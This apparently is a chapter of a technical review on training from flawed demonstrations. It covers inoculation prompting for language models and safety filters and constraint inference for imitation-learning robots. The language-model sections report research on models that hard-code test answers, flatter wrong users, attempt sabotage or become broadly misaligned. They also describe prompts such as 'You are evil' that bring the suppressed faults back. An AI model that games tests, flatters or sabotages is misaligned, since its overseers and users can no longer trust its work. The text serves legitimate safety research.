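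Few studies have directly tested what language models learn from examples that contradict their instructions. The best-known early experiment instead used examples that contradicted what models had learned about the meanings of words. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models classification examples with the labels swapped, so that a favourable review might be labelled "negative". Small models kept using the labels in their ordinary sense, while large ones could follow the swapped examples. Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow written requests, made models rely more on the ordinary sense.

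A later experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether examples can outweigh a request, though that was not its purpose. Wichers and colleagues asked Mixtral Instruct, an open model, to write Python functions that solve given problems. One version of the prompt included an example of a cheating solution, which worked only for the test case supplied. This one example did not make the model cheat, but they didn't try ten. In Jiao and colleagues' study of contradictory examples, a single wrong example did mislead small models, though it was competing with other examples.

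This evidence is too limited to show which signal today's strongest models follow, or how many examples it takes to change their behaviour. Size and instruction tuning had opposite effects in the 2023 experiments, and current models are both large and heavily instruction-tuned. It is safest to correct the examples.

### Faulty answers in training

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of requests and answers. It is behaviour cloning for text, so if the answers conflict with the requests, the model learns by default to imitate the answers. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on medical questions, where 95% of the training answers contained dangerous advice. Another language model scored the Llama model's answers to new questions for danger, from 0 to 100, and the average rose from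 22.9 before fine-tuning to 94.7 after it.

In October 2025, Wichers and colleagues proposed a remedy called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) also proposed it, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer leaves the faulty answers unchanged but rewrites the requests to ask for the fault, then returns to the ordinary requests after training. In the kitchen example, the three crossings would appear in the training data under the request "carry the cup to the shelf, straight over the laptop". Hindsight relabeling also rewrites requests to fit the behaviour, but it aims to teach the behaviour, while inoculation prompting aims to suppress it.

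### Why asking for the fault suppresses it

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain the effect with a formula for what a model becomes when training rewards several properties of an answer at once:

log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σ log c_i(x, y) + K(x)

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the answer, π₀ is the model before training and π* is the model after it. Each c_i scores how strongly the answer shows one property, such as tidy syntax or a hard-coded result. K doesn't depend on the answer. β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and is different from the demonstrator's β in earlier sections. Every property rewarded by the data adds a term, including ones the developer never wanted.

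Now add a prompt *P* that requests the unwanted property *u*. It works as an inoculation if

log π₀(y | x, P) − log π₀(y | x) ≈ λ · log c_u(x, y)

where λ is the strength of the effect. In other words, the prompt alone already makes faulty answers more likely, by an amount that grows with how faulty they are. Training only has to supply what is missing, and when the developer removes the prompt, its contribution disappears too.

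Suppose training would add 1 unit of log-probability for tidy syntax and 4 units for hard-coding the result. Without inoculation, training multiplies the odds of a hard-coded answer over a similar answer without the fault by e⁴, or about 55. If the inoculation prompt supplies 3 of the 4 units, training adds only 1, so those odds rise by a factor of about 2.7 under the ordinary request, and the model still learns the syntax in full.

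The sum in the formula assumes that the rewarded properties are statistically independent, which matters for one of the method's failures described below. Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea by planting an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence, in 5% of the training data for a small Llama model. An inoculation prompt during preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, substantially reduced the trait. Subtracting a score for the trait from the reward also substantially reduced it.

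Tan and colleagues tested the explanation differently. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer in German under the prompt "You are Alice" and in Spanish under "You are Bob". Then they fine-tuned it on German answers, all under the Alice prompt. The model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same fine-tuning made it answer in German as Bob too. So the Alice prompt kept German from spreading to Bob only if the model had already learned to answer in German as Alice. A version with Spanish and capital letters gave less consistent results.

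### What the experiments found

In their main experiment, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on Python problems. Each request contained one test case, and every training answer just returned the value that the test expected. This is a form of reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended task. A new answer counted as correct if it passed the visible test and two hidden ones.

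The model learned to hard-code when it was trained under the ordinary request. When the training instructions told it to write code for the given test only, it hard-coded less and solved more problems. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it solved more problems than it had before fine-tuning, although the training data contained no correct solutions. Wichers and colleagues think that it still learned syntax and the habit of following instructions from the cheating answers.

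Any change of prompt between training and testing might have had this effect, so they also trained with four unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#. These did much worse than the inoculation prompts. All four inoculation prompts also did better than leaving the training data unchanged and asking for a general solution at test time.

They repeated the comparison on three other faults:

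- **A false pattern.** Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in the training data, and the test data had the opposite pattern. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the false pattern had cost. Prompts that named the wrong feature, such as shoe size, did much worse.
- **Flattery.** A small model learned from maths conversations in which the user was always right, and it then agreed with users who were wrong. Telling it during training that the user's solution was correct reduced this. Telling it to praise the user did not, although the model then praised users less while still agreeing with them.
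- **Abuse.** A model learned to write persuasive replies from a Reddit forum, chosen partly because they were toxic. Four of five inoculation prompts lowered its harassment score compared with adding a request for a respectful reply at test time.

The flattery result suggests that the prompt suppresses quite precisely the trait it describes. Tan and colleagues found the same with two traits that always occurred together. They fine-tuned models on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. With the training prompt "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 almost never answered new questions in Spanish but still often used capitals, and a prompt about capitals had the reverse effect. Qwen2.5-7B, inoculated against Spanish, answered in capitalised English 35% of the time under a standard test prompt and 75% of the time when the prompt also told it to be concise.

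Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, the finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, can start giving harmful or anti-human answers on unrelated subjects. They produced it with three datasets, containing insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes in art and music. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in all three cases. The models kept the narrow fault, though, and still wrote insecure code without the prompt, probably because the prompt described general malice and not bad code. A placebo prompt that mentioned writing code but not the errors in it gave no protection.

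This also explains why, in earlier work by Betley and colleagues, training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the user requested the code for teaching. The request accounted for the insecure code, so the model could fit the examples with less change to its general behavior.

### Choosing the prompt

How much of a fault survives should depend on how strongly the inoculation prompt brings it out before training. Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula:

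after − before = k · (data − elicited)

"Before" and "after" are the rates of the fault under the ordinary request, "data" is its rate in the training answers, and "elicited" is its rate in the untrained model's answers when the inoculation prompt is present. The factor *k* is the share of the change that carries over from the inoculation prompt to the ordinary request. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini on 32 combinations of trait and prompt, *k* was consistently close to 1.

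Suppose a model cheats 2% of the time before training, and every answer in its training data shows cheating. If the inoculation prompt already makes the model cheat 90% of the time, the formula with k = 1 gives a cheating rate of 2 + (100 − 90) = 12% after training. Without an inoculation prompt, the formula gives 100%.

A practical way to choose a prompt is to try several on the untrained model and pick the one that best brings out the fault, which takes much less compute than several training runs. The correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the fault and how much protection it gave was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for abuse, and 0.57 for both flattery and Mixtral's cheating.

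The rule failed on the main coding experiment. It predicts that a prompt that doesn't elicit cheating before training will have no effect, but the prompts protected Qwen-2-7B even though none of them made it cheat beforehand, because it was a base model with no instruction tuning. One guess is that the model learned to follow instructions during the fine-tuning itself. Explaining away probably accounts for most of the effect, but not all of it. Tan and colleagues also found that when they tried to stop a model from becoming fond of owls, a training prompt about hating owls worked and one about loving birds didn't, so the word "owl" seemed to matter more than the prompt's meaning.

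### Reinforcement learning and released models

Both October papers tested only fine-tuning on recorded answers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning in Anthropic's coding environments. Models that learned to cheat there also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by attempting sabotage. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely went away. Tan and colleagues had seen the same pattern with insecure code.

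Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting on released models. According to its risk reports, as summarised in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), it applied the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure against misaligned generalisation in Claude Mythos Preview. These are Anthropic's own descriptions, and they don't isolate the method's contribution.

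Protection in reinforcement learning is only partial, as Wong and colleagues (2026, cited by Africa and Holmes) found for reward hacking. One likely reason is that the model writes its own training answers, so a prompt that invites cheating also produces more cheating to learn from. Azarbal and colleagues' variant, recontextualization, avoids this by generating the answers with a prompt that discourages the fault, then training on them with a prompt that permits it.

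### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model hasn't unlearned the fault. Tan and colleagues tested their inoculated insecure-code models with various system prompts. The models behaved well with no system prompt or a standard one about being helpful. "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" did so to some degree. Africa and Holmes describe work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026), which found that statements structured like an inoculation prompt but with the opposite meaning can trigger misalignment. Ordinary users could therefore set off the fault by accident. Wichers and colleagues also found that inoculation made two of the six models they checked more likely to show the fault on request.

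Inoculation can also block a trait that the developer wants. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful, with a prompt requesting playfulness. The model learned neither trait. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the prompt accounted for both. For example, if empathy scored 20 before training and 80 in the data, and the playfulness prompt alone raised it to 70, the explaining-away formula would give a gain of 10 points instead of 60. When the answers were playful and brief, two less closely related traits, inoculating against brevity left almost all of the playfulness. The formula's independence assumption therefore matters when traits are closely related.

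Small changes in wording can have large effects. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but it was much less effective when "Behave" was replaced with "Respond". Prompts with the word "malicious" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" reduced it much less. The developer also has to know about the fault in advance to describe it.

Wichers and colleagues found that inoculating data without the fault caused no significant loss on the tasks, though in one case the model became worse at following instructions in general. A developer who isn't sure whether the data contain a fault therefore risks fairly little by inoculating them.

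### Giving the clean examples a different prompt

Plain inoculation adds a request for the fault to every training example, so the model never sees the wanted behaviour without that request. Dymkiewicz and colleagues propose stratified inoculation prompting, which takes a small set of examples confidently judged free of the fault and repeats them until they make up a quarter of the training data. It pairs these examples with neutral prompts, unrelated statements, or requests for the opposite of the fault. The remaining examples keep the inoculation prompt.

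They tested this on six combinations of a wanted trait and a fault, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each, 5% of the distinct examples were clean and the rest showed both traits. The scores run from 0 to 100 and come from tests with a standard prompt:

| Fault | Wanted trait | Fault, ordinary fine-tuning | Fault, plain inoculation | Fault, stratified | Wanted trait, plain inoculation | Wanted trait, stratified |
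|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Introducing itself | 69.2 | 47.1 | 22.9 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| Capital letters | French | 83.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 52.9 | 71.2 |
| Poetic style | Stating its confidence | 67.4 | 16.4 | 11.4 | 67.9 | 81.0 |
| Dangerous sports advice | Historical background | 81.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
| Harmful financial advice | Technical terms | 89.9 | 76.7 | 17.4 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
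| Dangerous medical advice | Advice with conditions | 94.7 | 73.3 | 22.9 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

Plain inoculation did poorly on the three kinds of harmful advice. The stratified version brought every fault to within ten points of its level before fine-tuning, and it weakened the wanted trait only in the financial case. It also reduced emergent misalignment from 28.5% to 12.6% of answers after the financial data and from 29.3% to 10.6% after the medical data. Repeating the clean examples improved plain inoculation too, but the stratified version still did better, so the choice of prompts also matters.

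A simpler approach is to discard the faulty examples and train only on the clean 5%. With one pass through this small set, the model learned much less of the wanted trait, for example 40.0 against 83.0 for historical background. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the clean examples about twenty times to match the amount of training, clean-only training kept 91% of the wanted trait on average, against 97% for the stratified method, and the fault appeared less often under unrelated prompts. However, a check for garbled text rejected 287 of 600 answers from the model trained on financial data. Discarding the faulty examples may be the better choice if the clean set is large enough to avoid such damage.

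Using an inoculation prompt only on faulty examples requires someone to decide which examples are faulty. Dymkiewicz and colleagues knew which were faulty because they had built the data, and they deliberately mislabelled some to test the effect of errors. Labelling faulty examples as clean brought back much of the fault, while labelling clean examples as faulty did little harm. When it's unclear whether an example is faulty, it's therefore better to give it the inoculation prompt.

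In the kitchen example, the three demonstrations that cross over the laptop would come with a request to do so, and the other seven would come with ordinary requests. If the model separated the two kinds of request perfectly, it would never cross over the laptop under an ordinary request. It would go round the laptop 5/7 = 71% of the time and leave the cup on the counter the other 29%, because the two misses were not inoculated and would also come with ordinary requests.

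A prompt can also still bring out the fault after stratified training. In the French experiment, the inoculation prompt still produced capital letters, with a score of 90.6. Africa and Holmes replace the English prompt with a new word that users cannot type. They first teach the model the word while keeping its other weights frozen, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the fault, and questions such as which of two answers shows more of the fault. They then use the word as the inoculation prompt, and the developer deletes it from the model's vocabulary before release.

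The tests used three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. When someone typed the English inoculation prompt into models that had undergone stratified training, 12 to 32% of answers were misaligned in the informative cases. With the new word, at most 8% were. One of the three models lost part of the wanted trait, and the method failed on flattery and harassment. According to the paper's analysis, the method works by hiding the fault behind an input that users can't reach, and the fault remains in the model.

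## How can a stated safety rule hold when the demonstrations break it?

Inoculation prompts can make a fault rarer, but a rule like the one about the laptop has to hold on every trip. Three of the ten cup demonstrations break it, so the robot has to copy its demonstrators in most respects and depart from them in one. Researchers write this as imitation under a constraint:

minimise D(π, demonstrations) subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ d

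D measures how far the policy's behaviour is from the demonstrated behaviour, c(s, a) is the cost of a step, and E is an average over the policy's own runs. Suppose each trip over the laptop costs 1 in total and the limit *d* is 0.01. If D is the KL divergence, the closest permitted policy crosses the laptop in 1% of its runs, takes a detour in 71% and leaves the cup on the counter in 28%, with the last two in the same ratio as in the demonstrations. A limit on the average cost therefore allows some crossings unless *d* = 0, which rules them all out because costs are never negative and so can't cancel out.

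The cost limit has to come from the stated rule. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that can measure the cost but don't know the limit, and so use the demonstrators' average cost as the limit. This makes sense for a delivery driver whose fuel use shows roughly how much fuel was available. In the kitchen example, this method would permit crossings on 30% of trips.

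There are five main ways to enforce a rule, from weakest to strongest:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the demonstrations that break the rule | Nothing about the policy's own actions | A test that finds violations in a recording |
| Add a penalty for violations | Usually fewer violations, rarely none | A measure of each violation, and a weight that someone chooses |
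| Adapt the penalty with a multiplier | An average cost within the limit, if training converges | The same measure, the limit, and trials of the policy |
| Pull actions towards the safe set during training | Safe actions in the training situations, under conditions | The safe actions in each of those situations, and so a model of the motion |
| Check every action at run time | No violations, as long as the model of the world is right | The current position of every obstacle, a model of the motion, and a safe fallback |

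### Dropping the offending demonstrations

A policy trained only on the seven demonstrations that obey the rule can still carry the cup over the laptop, because it won't copy them perfectly. In *RAIL*, Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of policy on 184 safe demonstrations of a simulated arm moving a can to a bin. They used a diffusion policy and ACT, both of which predict a sequence of actions at a time. The diffusion policy collided with something in 27% of its steps and ACT in 35%, because they had learned to push aside the clutter around the can.

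### Penalties and multipliers

A penalty leaves every demonstration in the data, so the good parts of the crossings aren't lost. It adds a term to the training loss that grows with each violation. Suppose the cup is 8 cm wide, so its centre must pass at least 24 cm to the side of the direct line. Suppose also that the robot has only the crossings to imitate, which pull its path towards 0 cm. If *x* is the distance to the side, the loss with a squared penalty is:

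½x² + λ · ½(24 − x)²

The minimum is at x = 24λ/(1 + λ), which is 12 cm for a weight λ of 1, 21.8 cm for 10 and 23.8 cm for 100. No finite weight gives 24 cm, because the penalty's pull fades to zero at the edge of the safe region, but the demonstrations still pull outwards there. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, prove that squared penalties always have this bias when the demonstrations still pull outwards at the best safe solution. A larger weight shrinks the error but requires smaller training steps.

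A penalty proportional to the shortfall itself, λ(24 − x), does reach 24 cm once λ is at least 24. But the designer doesn't know that threshold in advance, and each wrong guess can mean retraining the policy. For a robot hand that turns objects into a given position, *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) reports that retraining with a larger penalty for drops takes 28 to 30 hours per object, and 42 hours for a wineglass.

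A Lagrange multiplier automates the search for λ. After each round of training, the learner measures the average cost and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + step · (average cost − d))

The weight λ rises while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. In the example, treat the shortfall 24 − x as the cost, with a limit of 0. The best path for a given λ is x = λ, so with a step size of 0.5 the path moves from 0 cm to 12, 18, 21 and 22.5 cm in successive rounds. It approaches 24 cm but breaks the rule in each of these rounds, so the learner should practise in a simulator or with an empty cup. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that the result is also sensitive to the starting value of λ.

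### Alternating imitation with safety steps

Cao and Borrelli train for imitation and safety in separate steps. Each round takes one step towards the demonstrated actions, then a block of safety steps, each of which finds the safe action nearest the policy's current one and moves the policy towards it. If the imitation step moves the cup's path a tenth of the way back to 0 cm and each safety step halves the remaining shortfall from 24 cm, the path settles at 21.8 cm with one safety step per round and within a quarter of a millimetre of 24 cm with seven. The number of safety steps per round grows slowly during training, while the imitation step stays the same.

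They tested this on a simulated racing car. The expert was a planning program that knew the car's dynamics, but it still broke the limits on position or heading in 31 of 120 episodes. The expert did most of the driving at first, and the learner gradually took over while the expert continued to supply an action for each situation. Cao and Borrelli then tested each trained policy without any run-time check, from 120 starting positions per training run:

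| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 s |
| Cloning the expert after a filter had corrected its actions | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 s |
| Penalty, at its best weight | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 s |
| Adaptive multiplier, better of two settings | 46 of 360 (12.8%) | 5.178 s |
| Alternating, one safety step per round | 84 of 720 (11.7%) | 5.142 s |
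| Alternating, growing to eight safety steps per round | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 s |

The full alternating method broke the limits about one-sixth as often as the best penalty, at nearly the same lap time. It also has a weight, which scales the safety steps. At weights of 10 and 100, it broke the limits in 1.2% of episodes, but at weights of 1 and below, it broke them in 12.7%, which is worse than the best penalty. By contrast, raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10 made laps slower and violations more frequent.

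The theory behind the method doesn't explain this result. Cao and Borrelli prove that alternation brings the actions in the training situations into the safe set, and they bound how far the result is from the best safe policy. The proof assumes a fixed set of recordings, an exact calculation of the nearest safe action, and safety steps that mostly move actions in the safe direction. In the racing task, the set of recordings grew during training, and the method used the best of 57 candidates as the nearest safe action. Only 6% to 7.5% of situations needed a correction, but because one network produces all the actions, 88% to 95% of the change from each safety block fell on situations that needed none.

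The gain seems to come from the data instead. Cao and Borrelli trained a plain clone from scratch on the recordings from one alternating run. That clone broke the safety rule in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 of 360 for a clone trained on recordings from a plain-cloning run. The safety steps had kept the learner in better places while the expert was advising it. Cao and Borrelli did not repeat the test with data from the penalty runs, so it's unclear why the penalty brought less of this benefit.

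A robot that makes ten trips a day with a 1% violation rate would carry a cup over the laptop about once every ten days. Cao and Borrelli recommend a run-time filter as a fallback because their guarantees cover only the training situations.

### Checking every action

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It passes safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones, usually with the closest safe alternative. One common version, the control barrier function, uses a safety margin *h*, such as the distance from the cup to the laptop, and requires:

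dh/dt ≥ −α · h

The margin may shrink no faster than α times its current size per second. With α = 1 per second, a cup 20 cm from the laptop may approach at up to 20 cm per second, a cup 5 cm away at up to 5 cm per second, and a cup at the edge not at all. If the policy proposes moving towards the laptop at 15 cm per second from 5 cm away, the filter cuts that part of the motion to 5 cm per second and leaves any sideways motion unchanged.

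RAIL, the filter that Jung and colleagues built, checks whole plans. The policy proposes 32 steps, of which the robot will carry out the first 8 or 16 before planning again. The filter makes two checks:

1. It computes a volume that is sure to contain everything the arm sweeps through during those first steps, including between one step and the next, and checks that this volume touches no obstacle.
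2. It looks for a backup plan that can bring the robot safely to a stop from the point where those steps end.

If both checks succeed, the robot carries out the steps and stores the new backup plan. If either fails, it follows the backup plan stored in the previous round. The robot therefore always has a safe way to stop, provided it had one at the start. The filter requires the robot's true state and the positions of the objects, and it must predict where the robot will be when the next plan begins.

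Jung and colleagues first tested RAIL in two simulated mazes, where the recordings included routes that hit the walls. The diffusion policy reached the goal in every run, but only 15% of runs were free of violations. With RAIL, it reached the goal safely in 97% of runs in one maze and 95% in the other. The backup planner alone did so in only 58% and 49% of runs, because it doesn't plan far ahead. A softer method, which steered the policy with a classifier trained on safe and unsafe steps, raised safe success from 15% to 18%.

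Over all the simulated tasks, the unfiltered policies collided in 5% to 35% of their steps, and RAIL reduced this to 0%. The effect on the can task was mixed:

| Policy | Delivered the can | Delivered it without a violation | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 723 |
| Diffusion policy with RAIL | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |
| ACT | 74% | 62% | 1,435 |
| ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% | 1,294 |

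The best-scoring policies sometimes scored well only because they often broke the rules, and their scores dropped a lot under the filter. If the test counts only delivered cans, a policy that shoves things aside to clear a path looks better than a careful one.

The filter could also raise the rate of safe deliveries. Jung and colleagues compared 32 versions, eight for each combination of policy type and replanning interval. All eight diffusion policies that replanned after 8 steps improved, by 4 to 16 percentage points. The ACT policies that replanned after 16 steps lost 7 points on average, and one lost 18. Frequent replanning probably helps because it gives the policy more chances to propose a plan the filter accepts. In one recorded run, the diffusion policy proposed one unsafe plan after another until the filter accepted a route through a narrow gap. A kitchen robot that has learned both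 crossings and detours could get round the laptop this way, but one trained only on crossings would keep proposing crossings.

### What happens after the filter steps in

A safety filter can prevent a collision but make the task fail by pushing the robot into situations that no demonstrator visited. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) avoids this with a filter called PACS, which slows or stops the robot without moving it off the path the policy intended. On three simulated tasks with a moving object on the table, the average success rate was 70% with no filter and 4% with a filter based on control barrier functions. With PACS, it was 69% when the filter allowed no contact with the object and 72% when it allowed gentle contact.

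The PACS filter was also tested around people, for example with a robot that sorted blocks while a person reached into the same space. Without a filter, the policies broke the safety limits in 56% of all time steps, and every run had at least one violation. With PACS there were no violations, and the success rate was 80%, compared with 79% without a filter. However, 30 clean runs on one task are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with violations in almost 10% of runs. The filter's proof is stronger evidence, but it assumes known limits on the person's speed, on measurement errors and on how far the robot strays from its planned path.

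Braking works when the obstacle will move away, but in the kitchen the cup would stop in front of the laptop and stay there. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lets the filter push the robot off its path and prepares the policy for this with more varied demonstrations. Without adding recordings, it replaces some repeats of the usual route with curved routes and routes shifted to the left or right, all of which complete the task. It reports safe success of up to 90%, compared with 0% for policies without a filter, and consistently better results than with repeats of the usual route. Differences between demonstrators make cloning harder, but they can be useful once a filter is in place, because a robot that has learned the left and right detours can carry on after the filter pushes the cup sideways.

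Adding a safety filter doesn't teach the policy the rule. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), a standard reinforcement learner trained with a filter collided in 98.3% of episodes in the hardest setting after the filter was removed. Adding a training loss that made the policy imitate the filtered actions eliminated these collisions in the training setting, but 2% to 13% of episodes still had a collision when the researchers raised the number of agents from three to sixteen. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

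### What the filter has to know

A filter can enforce a rule only about things it can locate. If someone nudges the laptop while the robot is fetching the cup, a filter that recorded the laptop's position only at the start will protect the place where it used to be. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a filter that recorded obstacles once, at the start, with one that tracked them at every step. They tested both on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark of arm tasks with obstacles, to which they added moving obstacles. Averaged over the four groups of tasks with moving obstacles, the robot collided in 76% of episodes without a filter, 71% with the filter that recorded obstacles once and 27% with the one that tracked them.

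The filter also has to account for the shape of whatever the robot is holding. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that covers the whole arm and the object in its grip. On the two original levels of SafeLIBERO, it raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. When the filter left out the held object, the figure was 76.7%. The laptop rule is about the cup, so a filter that tracks only the gripper could let the bottom of the cup hit the screen.

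Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the cameras never captured, objects that slipped in the grip, and errors in the simulator's contact physics. Filters that learn from camera images have more trouble. Those in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) had collision rates of 46% to 72% on two tasks, and versions given the true positions from the simulator were more reliable.

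### Three clean crossings prove very little

In all three laptop crossings, the cup reached the shelf without spilling, so a learner or a person reading the recordings might conclude that the rule is unnecessary.

If each crossing spills with probability *p*, the chance of three clean crossings in a row is (1 − p)³. This stays above 5% for any *p* up to 63%, so at 95% confidence the recordings are compatible with a spill on almost two crossings in three. When many crossings produce no spills, the upper limit on the spill rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of crossings, so it takes about 300 clean crossings to show that the rate is below about 1%.

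Whoever wrote the rule probably had a low accident rate in mind. If the true rate is 2%, the probability of three clean crossings is 94%, compared with 100% if crossings are perfectly safe. The recordings therefore favour the "perfectly safe" hypothesis by a factor of only 1.06. Someone who thought the rule was 95% likely to be justified should still think it about 94.7% likely after seeing them.

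Even 300 clean crossings might not justify breaking the rule, because a spill costs much more than a crossing saves. Suppose a crossing saves four seconds, worth 2 cents at $18 an hour, and a spill destroys a $1,000 laptop. Crossing is worthwhile only if fewer than one trip in 50,000 ends in a spill. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 150,000 clean crossings. Nobody will collect that many, so the case for or against the rule has to rest on other evidence, such as whether the cup has a lid.

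These figures assume independent trials under the same conditions, and demonstrations often violate both assumptions. People may delete the recording in which the coffee spilled, or move the cup over the laptop only when the cup is nearly empty. Either habit makes this path look safer than it will be for a robot that copies it with a full cup.

Policies trained with the same method also vary in how often they break the rule. In the racing study, the six runs of the best method had 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 and 2 violating episodes out of 120 each. A developer who had trained only the first policy would have seen no violations, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a violation rate of up to 2.5%. The fifth policy broke the rule in 4.2% of episodes.

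### When the filter freezes the robot

A rule can also be too strict. Suppose someone sets the filter to keep the cup 50 cm from the laptop, and walls stand 60 cm to each side of the direct line. The cup's centre would have to pass more than 70 cm to the side, which the walls block, so the robot stops in front of the laptop. It never breaks the rule, but it also never gets a cup to the shelf. This is why the studies above report safe success, meaning runs that finish the task without a violation.

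A robot can also freeze when a permitted route exists, because a filter that picks the closest safe action looks only one step ahead. If the policy keeps heading straight for the shelf, the filter stops the robot at the laptop's edge, since turning aside would change the policy's action more than staying still. Wilkinson and colleagues saw unnecessary failures of this kind when the task needed a longer plan and the policy's next move was unsafe.

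Other failures come from missing exceptions. A robot has to touch a cup to lift it, so a rule against touching objects needs an exception for the target. Park and colleagues infer the target from the policy's internal attention, and when that signal is unclear, their filter treats everything in the scene as an obstacle, including the cup. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced the success rate from 49.5% to 39.0% in one group of tasks, partly because the policy reached for objects that the filter kept it from touching. The safe success rate still rose from 20.8% to 38.2%, because most of the successes without the filter had involved a collision.

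The careful demonstrations are an easy way to check whether a rule is too strict. The five detours pass 30 cm to the side, which leaves 6 cm between the cup and the laptop, so a filter with a 5 cm margin accepts all five and one with a 10 cm margin rejects them all. If the filter rejects every demonstration that people regard as careful, the margin is probably wrong. If it accepts the detours and the robot still freezes, the rule does allow a path, and the problem is in the policy or in how the filter corrects it.

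## What rules can be inferred from demonstrations when none was stated?

A safety filter needs a rule, and people often don't state the rules they find obvious. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a friend who makes toast in your kitchen and knows without being told not to break the plates. A household robot doesn't know this, but it can learn from what people avoid. If people want to put a cup on the shelf quickly but keep taking a slower route, an unstated rule probably forbids the faster one.

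Chou and colleagues used this reasoning in 2018. Their method samples routes that score better than the demonstrated ones and infers that the forbidden thing lies somewhere on those routes but nowhere on the demonstrated ones. That usually leaves several candidates. The quick route to the shelf might pass over a laptop, a tea towel and a notebook, and a ban on crossing any one of them would explain the detours.

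### The rule that makes the demonstrations most likely

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the candidates with the noisily rational model. If C is a set of forbidden things, the probability of a trajectory is:

P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if τ obeys C, and 0 if it doesn't

Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that obey C. Adding a ban shrinks this sum, so every remaining trajectory becomes more likely. The best ban therefore removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated trajectory.

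Suppose that a crossing takes 8 seconds, a detour on either side takes 12, and each second reduces the reward by half a unit. With no rule, a demonstrator would cross exp(2)/(exp(2) + 2) = 79% of the time, and the chance that five demonstrators would all take a detour is about 1 in 2,300. If crossing were banned, they would always take a detour, so five detours are about 2,300 times as likely with the ban as without it.

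The detours are evidence of a ban because the demonstrators gave up time to take them. If crossing saved no time, people would cross on one trip in three even without a rule, and the same five detours would favour the ban by a factor of only 7.6.

The three crossings would have zero probability under the ban, so the method can't infer the rule. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that every demonstration must obey a constraint for the method to learn it, and leave a softer version to future work. A simple softer version would assume that people forget the rule on one trip in ten and act as if it didn't exist. The five detours then favour the rule by about 1,500 to 1 and the three crossings count against it by 1,000 to 1, so the overall odds are 1.5 to 1 in its favour. If people forget on three trips in ten, the odds rise to 16 to 1. The conclusion depends heavily on how often people forget, and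 eight trips are too few to estimate that well.

A narrower rule, "no full cup above the laptop", also fits every trip if the cup was empty in all three crossings and full in all five detours. The learner can find this rule only if its description of the situation includes how full the cup is.

The inferred rule shows what people avoided but not why. Scobee and Sastry's constraints include speed limits, which a driver could break, and the physical limits of a car's engine. If people reach around a laptop because their arms are too short to reach over it, a robot with a longer arm has no reason to do the same.

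### Forbidding everything nobody did

Suppose the demonstrators could also take a wider detour, 40 cm to either side, in 13 seconds, and all five careful demonstrators still passed at 30 cm. If the learner has already banned crossings, banning the wide detours too makes the five recordings another 11 times as likely. But nobody objects to a wide detour, and without the second ban there was a 9% chance that none of the five would take one.

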